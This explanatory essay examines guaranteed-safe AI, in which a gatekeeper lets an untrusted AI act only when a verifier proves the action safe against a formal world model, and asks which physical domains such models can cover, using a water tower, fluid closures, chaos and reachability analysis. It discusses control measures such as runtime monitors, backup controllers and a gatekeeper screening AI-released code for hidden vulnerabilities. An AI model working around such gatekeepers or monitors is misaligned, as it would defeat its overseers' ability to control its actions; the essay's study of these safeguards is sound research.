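# Physical domains that resist formal world modelling despite being governed by known laws

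## What must a formal world model do for AI safety?

A formal world model is a mathematical description of how a system's actions change the world, precise enough to prove things about. Aviation and railway engineers already rely on such models for particular machines. Some AI safety researchers have the more ambitious goal of letting a powerful AI system, whose inner workings nobody fully understands, act on the world only after a proof shows that the action is acceptable. A proof can only be about mathematics, so they need a formal model to represent the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this family of approaches guaranteed-safe AI and gave the standard description of it.

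Ordinary testing puts a finite set of questions to an AI model and counts the bad answers. Dalrymple (2024) pointed out in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, that a bad answer shows there is a problem, but finding none gives very little confidence about questions nobody asked. Dalrymple would prefer a bound on the probability of harm that holds across an infinite family of starting conditions. Testers can't check all of these one by one, but a proof can cover them if the world model it relies on is right.

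### A water tower, from proposal to action

Guaranteed-safe AI has three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that checks whether the specification holds relative to the world model and, if it does, produces an auditable certificate.

Suppose a town stores its water in a tower, and an AI system controls the inlet valve. Time runs in steps of ten minutes. With the valve fully open, inflow raises the water by 0.5 metres per step. The town draws off somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4 metres per step, and nobody knows in advance how much. Write *x* for the water level, *u* for the inflow the AI chooses and *d* for the draw. The world model is then one line:

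*x*(next) = *x* + *u* − *d*, with 0 ≤ *u* ≤ 0.5 and 0.1 ≤ *d* ≤ 0.4.

The safety specification is that *x* stays between 1 metre (below which the pumps run dry) and 9 metres (above which the tower overflows).

The level is now 6 metres, electricity is cheap tonight, and the AI proposes to leave the valve fully open for ten steps. The verifier computes the reachable set, meaning all the states the system can get to from here within a given time. After one step the level lies between 6.1 and 6.4 metres, and after *k* steps between 6 + 0.1*k* and 6 + 0.4*k*. At step seven the top of the range is 8.8 metres, which is within the limit, but at step eight it is 9.2, which is over it. The verifier therefore can't certify the plan, and the valve doesn't move. The AI then submits a seven-step plan with a certificate, which here is just the list of seven ranges that anyone can check by addition.

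The gatekeeper is a trusted system that allows an AI's proposed action, such as opening a valve, only if the action passes the verifier. Its decision doesn't depend on why the AI proposed the action or whether the AI's motives are good. It also doesn't need to be good at finding proofs, because checking a certificate is usually far easier than finding one. In Dalrymple's design, adapted frontier models search for the proofs and help human experts write the world model. A further training process shapes the acting AI into something the verifier can handle. Human teams audit the world model, since everything else depends on it.

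Suppose a water main cracks, which the model doesn't account for, and the draw rises to 0.45 metres per step. One step into the approved plan, the gauge reads 6.05 metres, just below the lowest level the model allows. A runtime monitor, which checks during operation that the real system still behaves in a way the model allows, detects the mismatch and hands the valve to a simple, trusted backup controller. This could be a float switch that opens the valve below 3 metres and closes it above 7, which can still handle the cracked main. If the main burst and drained a metre per step, the monitor would detect the problem just as quickly, but no valve setting could fill the tower as fast as it emptied. A monitor can therefore make up for a faulty model only if the error shows up in time and the backup still works under the real conditions.

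### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much assurance each can support.

- Level 0 has no explicit world model. Whatever the AI has absorbed about the world is implicit in its training data.
- Level 1 uses a trained black-box simulator: a neural network, say, that has learned from years of gauge readings to forecast the tower's level.
- Level 2 uses machine learning to generate probabilistic causal models, which state what influences what and with what probability. People can test the generator by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have already proposed.
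- Level 3 uses probabilistic causal models that human domain experts have audited in full, whether or not a machine helped to write them.
- Level 4 uses models that carry a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws.
- Level 5 drops the world model and demands that the specification hold in every possible world.

Level 5 only suits claims that don't depend on what the world is like, such as "this program returns a sorted list". It doesn't suit a claim that the tower won't flood, because in some possible worlds the tower floods whatever the valve does. The practical range for physical systems is lower, and Dalrymple aims at levels 2 to 4.

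Much of what AI developers currently call a "world model" is at around level 1. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argued that such systems are good at forecasting but usually leave out the operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds and causes that a safety argument needs. A network may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but a safety engineer needs to know what happens to a particular vehicle's risk when visibility drops and its sensors degrade. That is a question about intervention, which a correlation doesn't answer. Some researchers hope to close this gap with learning methods. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model while building a symbolic summary of it for a verifier to use, and cites work in which the error of such a summary is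 measurable.

Level 4 appeals to physics, but even for the water tower, physics does not supply every part of the model. The equation for the level follows from conservation of mass and the shape of the tank. The upper limit on the draw could also come from physics, since only so much water fits through the outlet pipe at a given pressure. But the lower limit of 0.1 metres reflects the town's habits, and no law of nature stops everybody from turning off their taps at once. A modeller who relies on physics alone has to let *d* fall to zero. The level can then reach 9 metres after six steps, so the verifier approves only six steps of filling instead of seven. Losing one step is a small sacrifice for a stronger foundation, but the loss may be much larger in other systems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, includes sound abstractions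 of physical laws among its directions but notes that they "remain challenging to construct".

### Soundness and precision

"Sound abstraction" has an exact meaning. Let *s* be the full state of the real system: every molecule of water, every tap in town. Let *F*(*s*, *a*) be the set of real states that can follow when the controller takes action *a*. The model works with a much smaller description, so there is a map α that throws away detail. For the tower, α(*s*) is simply the water level. Let *G*(*x*, *a*) be the set of levels that the model allows next. The model is sound if, for every real state *s* and action *a* within its intended range of use,

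whenever *s*′ is in *F*(*s*, *a*), α(*s*′) is in *G*(α(*s*), *a*).

The model lists everything the real system can do next, and may also list things the system can never do. Specialists call such a model a sound overapproximation.

The definition concerns a single step, but it carries over to whole histories. If the model covers the first real step, and covers the second from wherever the first ended, and so on, then every real history has a matching history in the model. So if no history in the model reaches a forbidden level, no real history does either. (The specification has to cooperate: every state that is really dangerous must map to one that the specification forbids. A tower can collapse at a perfectly acceptable water level.)

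Precision is how small the model's list is, and it is independent of soundness. In the ten-step plan, a good forecaster who knows that the town draws 0.25 metres on average predicts a final level of 8.5 metres. That prediction is precise and usually close to the truth, but it is unsound because the tower overflows on a quiet night. The world model's range of 7 to 10 metres is vague but sound. A model in which any level can follow any other would be sound for every water tower, but it would give only a vacuous guarantee, one from a model so cautious that it permits no useful action or yields no interesting conclusions. Whether models of hard domains can be sound without being vacuous is perhaps the most contested point in the proposal.

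People also disagree about how much of the world the model has to contain. In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, a defender of the approach argued that the model only has to predict the variables mentioned in the safety specification, over the range of actions the AI might take. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given magnitude without modelling the climate. A sceptic replied that this restriction may not make the model any smaller, because a safety variable can depend on the rest of the world through any number of intermediate variables. The sceptic gave the example of a gatekeeper that must stop an AI from releasing dangerous code. Unless the gatekeeper's model can tell code with a hidden vulnerability from harmless code, it can never let any code through, and a model that good might need to be nearly as capable as the AI.

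Both are right about their own examples, but the examples differ. The bridge proof takes the magnitude of the earthquake as given. That one number can stand in for everything geologists don't know about faults because the ground can shake a bridge only in ways that engineers understand. The tower model likewise represents an entire town as a number between 0.1 and 0.4. A model can stay small when the rest of the world affects the safety variable through only a few channels and somebody can put a trustworthy limit on each. Whether these conditions hold depends on the domain, so they have to be established separately for each one.

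### Probability and nondeterminism

The model of the tower lists the possible draws without assigning them probabilities. This is called nondeterminism, and it means that a proof must cover every case. The alternative is to assign a probability to each draw, which usually permits more but requires the modeller to know more.

Suppose the draw averages 0.25 metres per step with a standard deviation of 0.05. Filling for ten steps from 6 metres causes an overflow if the town uses less than 2 metres in total, against an expected 2.5. If the ten draws are independent, the usual bell-curve approximation puts the chance of this at about 8 in 10,000, which many operators would accept. But draws within one night are hardly independent. On a public holiday, for example, half the town is away for all ten steps. In the extreme case, where a single deviation applies to the whole night, the average and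 spread at each step are unchanged, but the chance of overflow is about 16 percent. A modeller who assumes independence could therefore get every individual step right and still underestimate the chance of overflow by a factor of two hundred.

Nondeterminism avoids this problem because it makes no assumption about independence. But it requires planning for the worst draw at every step, which is far too pessimistic on most nights. Dalrymple therefore wants a modelling language that can combine probabilities, where people know them, with ranges where they don't. In the tower, the modeller might trust the spread and the independence of the draws but know only that the average lies between 0.22 and 0.28. The verifier then uses the least favourable average, 0.22, and certifies that the chance of overflow is at most about 10 percent.

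Ranges have another advantage when the controller is a powerful AI. Probabilities estimated from past operation describe the situations that past operators got into. An AI that searches hard for high-scoring plans may reach situations that no operator encountered, where those probabilities are of little use but a range that holds for every action is still valid.

### How small errors add up

Nobody will ever be certain that a world model is sound, so the sensible thing is to ask how much a little doubt costs. The paper by Dalrymple and colleagues has a simple bound for this. Suppose that at each step, given that the model has been right so far, the probability that the real system does something the model doesn't allow is at most *e*. The chance of getting through the first step without such an error is at least 1 − *e*, the chance of getting through two is at least (1 − *e*) × (1 − *e*),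 and so on. As long as no error occurs, the real history is one that the proof covers. Hence a guarantee proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

If a model is right 9,999 times in 10,000 (*e* = 0.0001) and *n* = 10,000, the bound is about 0.37. For the water tower, 10,000 steps take roughly ten weeks, so even a flawless proof about this model supports only about a 37% guarantee over that period.

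The figure of 0.37 is a lower bound. The true chance of staying safe may be much higher, because many errors do no harm (the cracked main didn't flood anything). But the proof guarantees only the lower bound, and the purpose of the exercise was to get a guarantee. The bound also assumes that *e* limits the chance of error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If *e* limits only the overall chance of error at each step, errors could fall on different steps in different runs, and the lower bound drops to 1 − *n* × *e*, which in this case is zero.

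A better guarantee, of 99 percent over the same 10,000 steps, needs *e* to be about one in a million. Showing this by testing alone, with the usual 95 percent confidence, takes about three million independent steps without an error, or 57 years of perfect records from the water tower. The records would also have to cover the kinds of action that the AI will choose. The practical case for level 4 is that if conservation of mass already rules out a class of error, nobody needs decades of records to show that those errors don't occur.

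Shorter horizons also help, but only partly. Over 100 steps the same model supports a guarantee of 99 percent, and Dalrymple's programme requires guarantees only over a finite horizon, with a backup to switch to when verification fails. But over a hundred consecutive windows of 100 steps, the guarantee falls to the same 37 percent, unless a monitor catches the errors before they do damage.

### Which domains are supposed to qualify

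According to Dalrymple, a suitable early application should be "known in principle", meaning that there is a solid scientific consensus about how it works and people can measure it in enough detail. It should also be "predictable in principle", meaning that it is not swamped by sensitivity to initial conditions. The remaining difficulty should come from having many interacting parts or, less desirably, from slow computation. Dalrymple's candidates include real-time power dispatch, supply chains, research and development planning, clinical trials and the spread of infectious disease. They also include climate and weather prediction, which seems to conflict with the second criterion because weather is sensitive to initial conditions.

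Proponents have been fairly candid about what they leave out. Answering critics in 2025, they again put forward electrical grids, supply chains and research processes as good fits. They disclaimed safe chatbots, on the grounds that natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety in it. They also disclaimed systems dominated by chaotic dynamics, and problems that turn on what individual people do, unless the individuals average out in large numbers. (The programme's own focus has since widened from the control of physical systems to areas such as software and hardware verification, according to ARIA (2025).)

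A formal world model can support a guarantee only in domains where there is consensus about how the particular system works, where measurements are available, and where the system's behaviour is predictable. Conversation falls outside these domains because it has no known governing equations. Power grids, silicon wafers, living cells and the atmosphere all obey well-understood physical laws, but that alone does not ensure that they meet any of these criteria.

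The water tower was an easy example because it avoids five obstacles found in other physical systems. In a chaotic system, nearly identical starting states diverge so fast that the reachable set soon includes both safe and unsafe outcomes. When processes at different scales interact, the modeller must replace those too small or too fast to represent with an added rule, called a closure, which may be wrong. When mechanisms are unknown, the modeller lacks the right equations at the level where people need predictions, even if the underlying laws are settled. When data are missing, the modeller lacks the starting state or parameter values that the equations need. Even with the equations and the data, a proof may require too much computation.

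## Do known laws of physics amount to a model?

A single physical theory covers the matter in power lines, silicon wafers, cells and clouds, and no experiment under everyday conditions has contradicted it. Some advocates of provable safety take this as a sign that the physical world is ready for formal modelling. They have a strong case that the laws are complete at one level of description, but nobody writes safety specifications at that level, and deriving a higher-level description from it takes many steps.

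### The laws behind everyday life

The theory combines the Standard Model of particle physics, which describes the known particles and every force except gravity, with the version of Einstein's general relativity that holds when gravity is weak. The physicist Frank Wilczek called the combination the Core Theory. According to *Physics in 100 Years* (2015), the word "model" suggests a makeshift theory that will be replaced, but these equations have passed far more demanding tests than chemistry, biology or engineering requires.

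Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, argued that people can trust the Core Theory even in everyday situations where nobody has tested it. The Core Theory is an effective field theory, which describes what particles do below some energy and absorbs whatever happens above it into the values of its parameters. The structure of such a theory indicates where it should stop working. The structure of Newton's law of gravity did not, so before it failed, nobody could have said whether it would fail for strong gravity, very weak gravity or fast-moving bodies. For the Core Theory, the limit depends on the energy of individual particles as they collide. Accelerators have explored this up to about 100 billion electron volts, whereas a bond between two carbon atoms involves 3.6 electron volts and the nuclear reactions in the Sun involve at most 100 million.

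Carroll then considered what the theory might still be missing. Known particles could behave in unexpected ways, but at low energies the mathematics allows only tiny corrections. There could also be unknown particles, but in quantum field theory any particle that can bounce off an electron can also emerge when an electron meets its antiparticle, so colliders should already have produced anything that interacts noticeably with ordinary matter. One precise experiment looked for unseen products in the decay of a heavy particle called the Z boson. It found the equivalent of 2.984 kinds of neutrino, give or take 0.008, and physicists know of three. Neutrinos hardly affect daily life. About 10²¹ pass through a human body in a lifetime, and roughly one interacts with an atom there. Any unknown force that reaches further than a tenth of a millimetre must be weaker than gravity.

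Carroll considers all this good reason for belief but says that proof is out of reach. Loopholes include a force that depends on how the particles in a whole object are arranged. Carroll also calls it "ludicrous" to claim that anyone has the correct theory of the higher levels, though that is the conclusion a modeller would most like to draw.

### An argument about freezing water

A critic of guaranteed-safe AI argued in 2024 that proofs work on symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They showed that bugs in the program wouldn't cause a failure, but they proved nothing about the descent itself, or even about a short circuit in the computer running the program. One analysis the critic cited attributes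 about a fifth of the risk in a Mars mission to software. The critic added that even with complete rules, modellers would lack the starting data, and that the most advanced simulation of life at the time covered one very simple cell.

A computer scientist who advocates provably safe systems replied, citing Carroll, that humanity does have a complete formal account of the fundamental laws, and that each engineering discipline also has its own precise models based on physics and experiment. People are now translating these models into Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs.

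Other readers then argued over whether the laws could account for the freezing of water. One sceptic pointed out that nobody can calculate everyday phenomena from quantum field theory, so nobody would know if turbulence or some common material conflicted with it. The approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors have little in common, and people find them by looking at experiments. Someone who knew quantum field theory perfectly but had never seen water freeze could not predict details such as the high-pressure form ice VII.

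A physicist argued that an infinitely powerful computer, given only the Standard Model, would calculate water's freezing point correctly. Real calculations require simplifying the physics in steps. Physicists can ignore the weak nuclear force, which causes certain radioactive decays, and gravity between molecules, which is negligible. The strong nuclear force binds quarks into protons, neutrons and nuclei. Supercomputers can calculate a proton's mass from this force, but the physicist estimated that they could handle only about two protons or neutrons at once, and an oxygen nucleus has sixteen. Physicists therefore switch to an approximation that treats protons and neutrons as the basic units. That leaves nuclei, electrons and light, described by a theory so accurate that two very different measurements of its central constant agree to one part in a hundred million. Chemists then use that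 theory to simulate molecules without fitting any parameters. The physicist said that each step loses accuracy, but that people know what they are leaving out and why.

The physicist and the sceptic disagree about whether a perfect calculation would match experiment, and about how much the approximations depend on people having seen the answer first. They agree that nobody can do the perfect calculation, and the physicist concedes that the sceptic is probably right about formal verification. The computer scientist accepts that engineering models contain measured numbers, but thinks they are good enough to prove things about.

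The physicist has the better case about the perfect calculation. It would be very odd for some unknown effect to change how water freezes and leave no trace in any precision experiment on the particles that water is made of. But nobody can do that calculation, so a verifier needs a limit on the error of each approximation, and knowing exactly what an approximation omits doesn't guarantee such a limit. Density functional theory, which the physicist cites as evidence, is an example. For decades it was almost the only practical way to calculate a semiconductor's band gap, the energy it takes to free an electron to carry current, and its results were always too small. The physicist counted this error in its favor, since nobody had tuned the method to give the right answer, but the error also shows that a principled approximation can be wrong in the same direction for decades.

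### What a modeller has to add

Suppose the operators of a town's water tower want to predict the pressure in the main that runs from the tower to the town. The laws of fluid motion have been known for nearly two centuries, but the modeller still has to supply a lot more before using them to calculate the pressure.

The modeller must first choose a state description, meaning the quantities to track. Newton could describe the orbits of the planets without knowing what was inside them, as *Effective Field Theory for Spontaneously Broken Symmetry* (2024) points out. *The Hierarchy Problem* (2020) gives the example of a ball rolling down a ramp, which nobody would want to predict by starting from quantum electrodynamics. For the water main, flow and pressure at a few hundred points may be enough, but the right choice depends on the question. A description that follows only slow changes in pressure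 will miss the surge when somebody slams a valve shut, which may be what bursts the pipe.

The model then needs the water's current speed at each of those points as starting data. A real water main might have gauges at only five of them.

A model also needs parameters, such as the density and viscosity of water and the stiffness of the pipe. In principle most of these follow from the Core Theory, but in practice people measure them. *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective* (2019) defends this practice on the grounds that calculating from the lower-level theory is often nearly impossible, while the higher-level theory describes its own phenomena equally well once data have fixed its constants. This is a good defence for the viscosity of water, which at a given temperature is the same in every pipe, but a weaker one for the roughness of a pipe that has been rusting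 for sixty years, because measurements of other pipes provide only limited information about it.

Boundary conditions describe what happens at the edges of the system, which here are the pipe walls, the water surface in the tower and several thousand taps. The fluid equations determine what the water does given the state of the taps, but not when people will open each one.

### What averaging leaves behind

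Even with all of this, the modeller needs a closure for the smallest motions. The flow in a water main is turbulent, with eddies ranging from nearly the width of the pipe down to a fraction of a millimetre, and no gauge could record them all. Operators don't care about individual eddies, so the modeller averages them away.

The equations multiply the velocity by itself, and the average of a product is not the product of the averages. If water passes a point at 1 metre per second half the time and at 3 metres per second the other half, its average speed is 2, and the square of that is 4. But the average of the squares is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The extra 1 comes from the fluctuations and can't be calculated from the average speed alone.

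For a fluid of constant density, the Navier–Stokes equations are

∂*v*/∂*t* + (*v*·∇)*v* = −∇*p* + ν∇²*v*, with ∇·*v* = 0.

Here *v* is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure divided by the density, and ν measures viscosity. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of water. The right side contains the push from pressure differences and the drag from friction. The condition ∇·*v* = 0 means that water neither piles up nor disappears.

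Now write *v* = *V* + *v*′, where *V* is the average velocity and *v*′ is the fluctuation around it, which averages to zero. In most terms, averaging simply puts *V* in place of *v*. The exception is the term that contains *v* twice. For any two components *i* and *j* of the velocity,

average of *v*ᵢ*v*ⱼ = *V*ᵢ*V*ⱼ + *R*ᵢⱼ, where *R*ᵢⱼ = average of *v*′ᵢ*v*′ⱼ.

The averaged equation is therefore

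∂*V*/∂*t* + (*V*·∇)*V* = −∇*P* + ν∇²*V* − ∇·*R*.

The averaged equation looks like the original except for the last term, which is the effect of the eddies on the average flow. Before averaging, there were four equations for four unknowns at each point (three components of velocity, and the pressure). *R* adds six unknowns and no equations. The modeller can derive equations for *R* from the original ones, but these contain averages of three fluctuations multiplied together, and the equations for those contain averages of four. However far the modeller goes, there are more unknowns than equations, although every equation in the series is exact.

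The usual closure assumes that the eddies act like extra friction. *R* is then a coefficient multiplied by how sharply the average velocity changes from place to place. Unlike viscosity, which is a property of water, this coefficient differs between a straight pipe and a bend, and between the wall of a pipe and its centre, so modellers fit it to measurements of similar flows. This works well in a long straight main, which engineers have measured for over a century. But if an AI finds a pattern of valve movements that no operator has tried, the closure may be wrong, and better values for the other parameters won't fix it. This is structural model error, which comes from wrong or missing equations rather than wrong parameter values. Weather models need closures for clouds for much the same reason.

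### Can anyone rebuild the world from its laws?

Philip Anderson, a physicist who studied solids, made the classic argument that such additions will always be needed. In his essay *More Is Different* (1972), he rejected what he called the constructionist hypothesis, which *Geometric flows and the Swampland* (2023) describes as the claim that all empirical data could be reconstructed from fundamental laws. Anderson accepted that everything obeys those laws, but denied that anyone who knows them can therefore start from them and work upwards. One of his examples was the ammonia molecule, which turns inside out about thirty billion times a second, so that over time it favours neither orientation. A sugar molecule is too big to do this. The laws allow left-handed and right-handed sugars almost equally, but living things make mostly one kind, and a chemist has to find out which by observation.

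Physicists have known the equation that governs electrons and nuclei since the 1920s, but Robert Laughlin and David Pines concluded in *The Theory of Everything* (2000) that no computer will ever solve it accurately for large numbers of particles. If it takes *N* numbers to store the quantum state of one particle, it takes *N*^*k* to store the state of *k* particles. On a crude grid of 1,000 numbers per particle, storing the state of the ten electrons in a single water molecule takes 10³⁰ numbers.

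The same essay also describes some large-scale behaviour that is extremely regular and doesn't depend on microscopic details. For example, in a strong magnetic field at low temperature, the electrical resistance of certain thin layers takes the same precise values whatever impurities the sample contains. Modellers can rely on a law like that without having derived it from microscopic laws.

The computer scientist in the 2024 exchange also pointed out that a proof doesn't have to simulate anything. For an ideal weight on a spring, conservation of energy limits how far the weight can swing, so the limit can be proved without computing the weight's path. The model of the water tower uses conservation of mass in a similar way. But a conserved total often isn't detailed enough for a safety specification. A limit on the total energy in a water main doesn't rule out much of it reaching one weak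 joint.

The philosophers and earth scientists Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz raised a different objection in *Science* in 1994. They argued that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, in the sense of establishing that it is true. Natural systems are open, so influences that the model omits can always enter from outside. A good match with past data can support a model but can't prove it true, because two different models can match the same data, and errors within one model can cancel out.

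Engineered systems are also open to outside events. In 2024 a container ship lost electrical power and struck a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, and the collapse killed six people. The laws of structural mechanics held throughout, but a model of the bridge under wind and traffic could have been accurate and still failed to predict the collapse because it did not include the ship.

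One reply is that Oreskes and colleagues demand too much of models. Engineers don't need a true model of everything around a bridge, only one that is reliable over a stated range of conditions, and the millions of bridges in daily use suggest that they know how to make such models. A sound overapproximation isn't true in Oreskes and colleagues' sense either, since it may include many events that never happen. The reply answers most of the objection, but someone still has to claim that no event the model leaves out will happen. Because that claim is about an open system, only observation can support it. Builders can make the claim safer by changing the system, for example with barriers that stop a ship before it reaches the pier, which is part of the case for designing systems to be verifiable.

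### From colliding particles to a fluid

In a few cases, mathematicians have proved that one level of description follows from another. Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's sixth problem*, derived equations of fluid motion from Newton's laws for colliding particles, as David Hilbert had proposed in 1900. Kenig (2026), in *On particles and waves*, describes the work for which Deng received a Fields Medal in 2026.

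The particles are *N* identical hard balls of diameter ε in a box of width 1. A ball that leaves through one face re-enters through the opposite one. The balls move in straight lines and bounce off each other without losing energy. The first stage of the proof derives the Boltzmann equation from the motion of these balls. The equation tracks only the share of balls at each position and velocity, and it treats two balls that are about to collide as statistically independent. Earlier collisions can break this independence by correlating balls that have collided, directly or through others. In 1975 Oscar Lanford proved that the equation holds for a short time. Deng and colleagues extended the proof to any period over which the equation has a well-behaved solution, by showing that the collision histories that break independence are too rare to matter.

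In the second stage, collisions become increasingly frequent, and the Boltzmann equation reduces to the equations of fluids. Earlier mathematicians had already worked out most of this stage. For a gas near equilibrium, the result is the Navier–Stokes equations above and an equation for how density and heat spread.

The conditions are narrow. As the balls shrink, their number grows so that *N*ε² stays equal to a fixed collision rate, α. The total volume of the balls is then proportional to *N*ε³ = αε, which shrinks to nothing. The theorem therefore concerns a gas in which the particles fill almost none of the space, whereas in liquid water the molecules are practically touching. The fluid solution also has to stay smooth for the whole period *T*, and when α is at least 1 the proof requires that

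α × max(1, α*T*) be much smaller than √(log |log ε|).

For ordinary air in a box one metre wide, ε is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and α is about three million. The right side of the theorem's condition is then roughly 1.75, while the left side is at least three million, however short the period, so air does not meet it. Deng and colleagues remark that the condition would be hard to improve with their methods. This does not cast doubt on the fluid equations for air, which experiments support extremely well. But a verifier that required a proof from the molecules upwards could not get one from this theorem, even for a box of air.

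*Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (2025) goes further, objecting that the limit yields a rescaled gas, not a true fluid, and that Hilbert's problem stays open until there is a theory for all densities. Kenig notes that attempts to get from particles to fluids without the Boltzmann equation have so far needed extra assumptions, such as artificial random forces.

The theorem's guarantee is also only probabilistic. The balls start in a random arrangement, and the conclusion holds with a probability that approaches certainty, but not for every arrangement. Newton's laws work equally well backwards, so if a gas has spread out from one corner of a box and someone reverses every velocity exactly, the gas will gather in the corner again, which no fluid equation predicts. Strictly speaking, then, the fluid model is not a sound overapproximation of the particles, because it doesn't cover some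 states that the laws permit. The gap is harmless here, since no AI can set the velocities of 10²⁵ molecules. But a proof that links a world model to fundamental physics will often have to be about probabilities, even where the laws themselves are deterministic.

### Equations that break down

The condition that the fluid solution must stay smooth is a real restriction. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether smooth three-dimensional motion under the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof, with a version in Lean, that it can. The proof shows that the equations can develop a singularity in finite time, where the solution stops being smooth and some quantity in it grows without limit. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium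 Prize Problems* (2026), a group of 10,000 AI agents found the proof.

Real water can't move infinitely fast. Well before a singularity, the flow would involve distances so small or speeds so great that water would no longer behave as a continuous fluid of constant density, and the equations would no longer describe it. So the proof reveals a limit of the model. It also means that a verifier needs a proof, for the case at hand, that the equations have a smooth solution at every later time. Mathematicians proved this long ago for flows in two dimensions and for sufficiently gentle flows in three.

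*Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) examines which outside forces can cause a breakdown, which bears on how special the conditions for one are. For the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations* (2026) constructs a smooth starting flow that breaks down in a box without walls. Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou had earlier proved a breakdown for a frictionless fluid inside a cylinder. But their theorem depends on the cylinder's solid wall, as *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) emphasises, so proving a breakdown in a fluid that fills all of space is a different mathematical problem, even though the equations are the same.

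Quantum Yang–Mills theory is the part of the Core Theory that describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Physicists calculated with it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). Carroll's argument never depended on such a proof, because an effective field theory does not cover the very shortest distances, where the difficulty of defining Yang–Mills theory arises.

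## When do chaos and computational hardness stop a proof?

A verifier can fail because a system is chaotic, even when the equations for the system are exactly right. Even without chaos, working out which states the system can reach may take more computation than anyone has, and for some classes of system no algorithm can do it in general. Critics of guaranteed-safe AI cite both problems, and both are easy to overstate, because each stops a verifier from answering some questions about a system but not others.

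### How fast errors grow

Take two copies of a system whose starting states differ by a tiny distance *d*₀, and let both run. In a chaotic system the distance between them grows roughly exponentially:

*d*(*t*) ≈ *d*₀ × e^(λ*t*).

The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which two nearly identical states move apart. Formally, it is the limit of (1/*t*) × ln(*d*(*t*)/*d*₀) as first *d*₀ goes to zero and then *t* goes to infinity. Roughly, a system is chaotic if λ is positive and the motion stays bounded.

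If errors double every 1.5 days, λ is ln 2 / 1.5, or about 0.46 per day. A forecast becomes useless when its error reaches some tolerance *D*, which happens after a time

*T* = (1/λ) × ln(*D*/*d*₀).

Starting data a thousand times better make *d*₀ a thousand times smaller. This adds ln(1000)/0.46 to *T*, or about 15 days. (A thousand is roughly ten doublings, and ten doublings take 15 days.) The next 15 days require data a million times better than the original. (The real atmosphere may be less generous, since its smallest motions have much shorter doubling times.)

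Whether this matters depends on how long the guarantee has to last. The orbits of the planets are chaotic too. The astronomer Jacques Laskar estimated that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today would grow to about 150 metres in 10 million years, but to 150 million kilometres in 100 million years. That growth is too slow to matter for a thirty-year satellite mission.

The exponent is also an average, so a verifier can't rely on it. Errors grow much faster from some states than from others, and a proof has to cover the worst case. The formula also holds only while the error is small. Once the two copies are as far apart as the system's bounds allow, the distance stops growing, which is very useful.

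### How a verifier computes reachable sets

For the water tower, addition was enough to find the range of possible levels. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) describes what a verifier does when the model is a set of differential equations. The verifier represents sets of states as shapes that a computer can store, such as boxes, ellipsoids or zonotopes (symmetrical shapes built by adding line segments together). It starts with a shape that contains every possible starting state, then computes a slightly larger one that contains every state the system could reach during a short time step, whatever the disturbances. It then advances that shape one time step at a time until the end of the period.

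If none of these shapes touches an unsafe state, the system is safe for the whole period. If one does, the real system may be able to become unsafe, or the overlap may involve only the padding around the true reachable set. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan give the example of two versions of an insulin pump controller. Their tool proved that one version keeps a modelled patient's blood glucose below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours, but it couldn't prove this for the other, which leaves open whether that version is dangerous.

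The method is attractive because it covers rare cases. Chen and Sankaranarayanan simulated one small model 5,000 times from random starting states, and only six runs entered a particular mode of operation. They also report more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a safety violation that a more exhaustive search found quite easily.

The padding can grow very large, however, even for very simple systems. Suppose a square with sides of length 1 rotates about its centre, and a verifier can store only upright boxes. After the square has turned by 45 degrees, its corners point up, down, left and right, and the smallest upright box around it has sides of √2, about 1.41. The verifier has stored only this box, so it rotates the box instead of the square, and after another 45 degrees it needs a box with sides of 2. A full turn takes eight of these steps, which return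 the square to its starting position at its original size but make the box (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide. After a second turn the box is 256 times as wide as it was at the start.

Specialists call this the wrapping effect. Taking smaller time steps makes it worse. Turning a box by an angle θ of up to 90 degrees widens its enclosure by a factor of cos θ + sin θ, so steps of one degree widen the box about 480-fold per full turn. As the steps shrink, the factor per full turn approaches e^(2π), about 535. The box grows exponentially, just as errors do in a chaotic system, but a rotation has a Lyapunov exponent of zero. A computed reachable set that grows exponentially is therefore weak evidence that a system is chaotic, because the growth may come only from a poor choice of enclosing shapes.

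There is a very good remedy for linear systems, in which the combined effect of two disturbances is the sum of their separate effects. In the plain method, every time step adds the latest disturbances to the shape, so its description gets longer. Programs then replace it with a simpler, slightly larger shape, and the extra padding carries over into the next step. Althoff and colleagues explain how to avoid this by moving the effect of the starting states and the effect of each disturbance forward separately, and adding them up only to get the answer. The shapes being moved never become more complicated, so the program doesn't need to simplify them.

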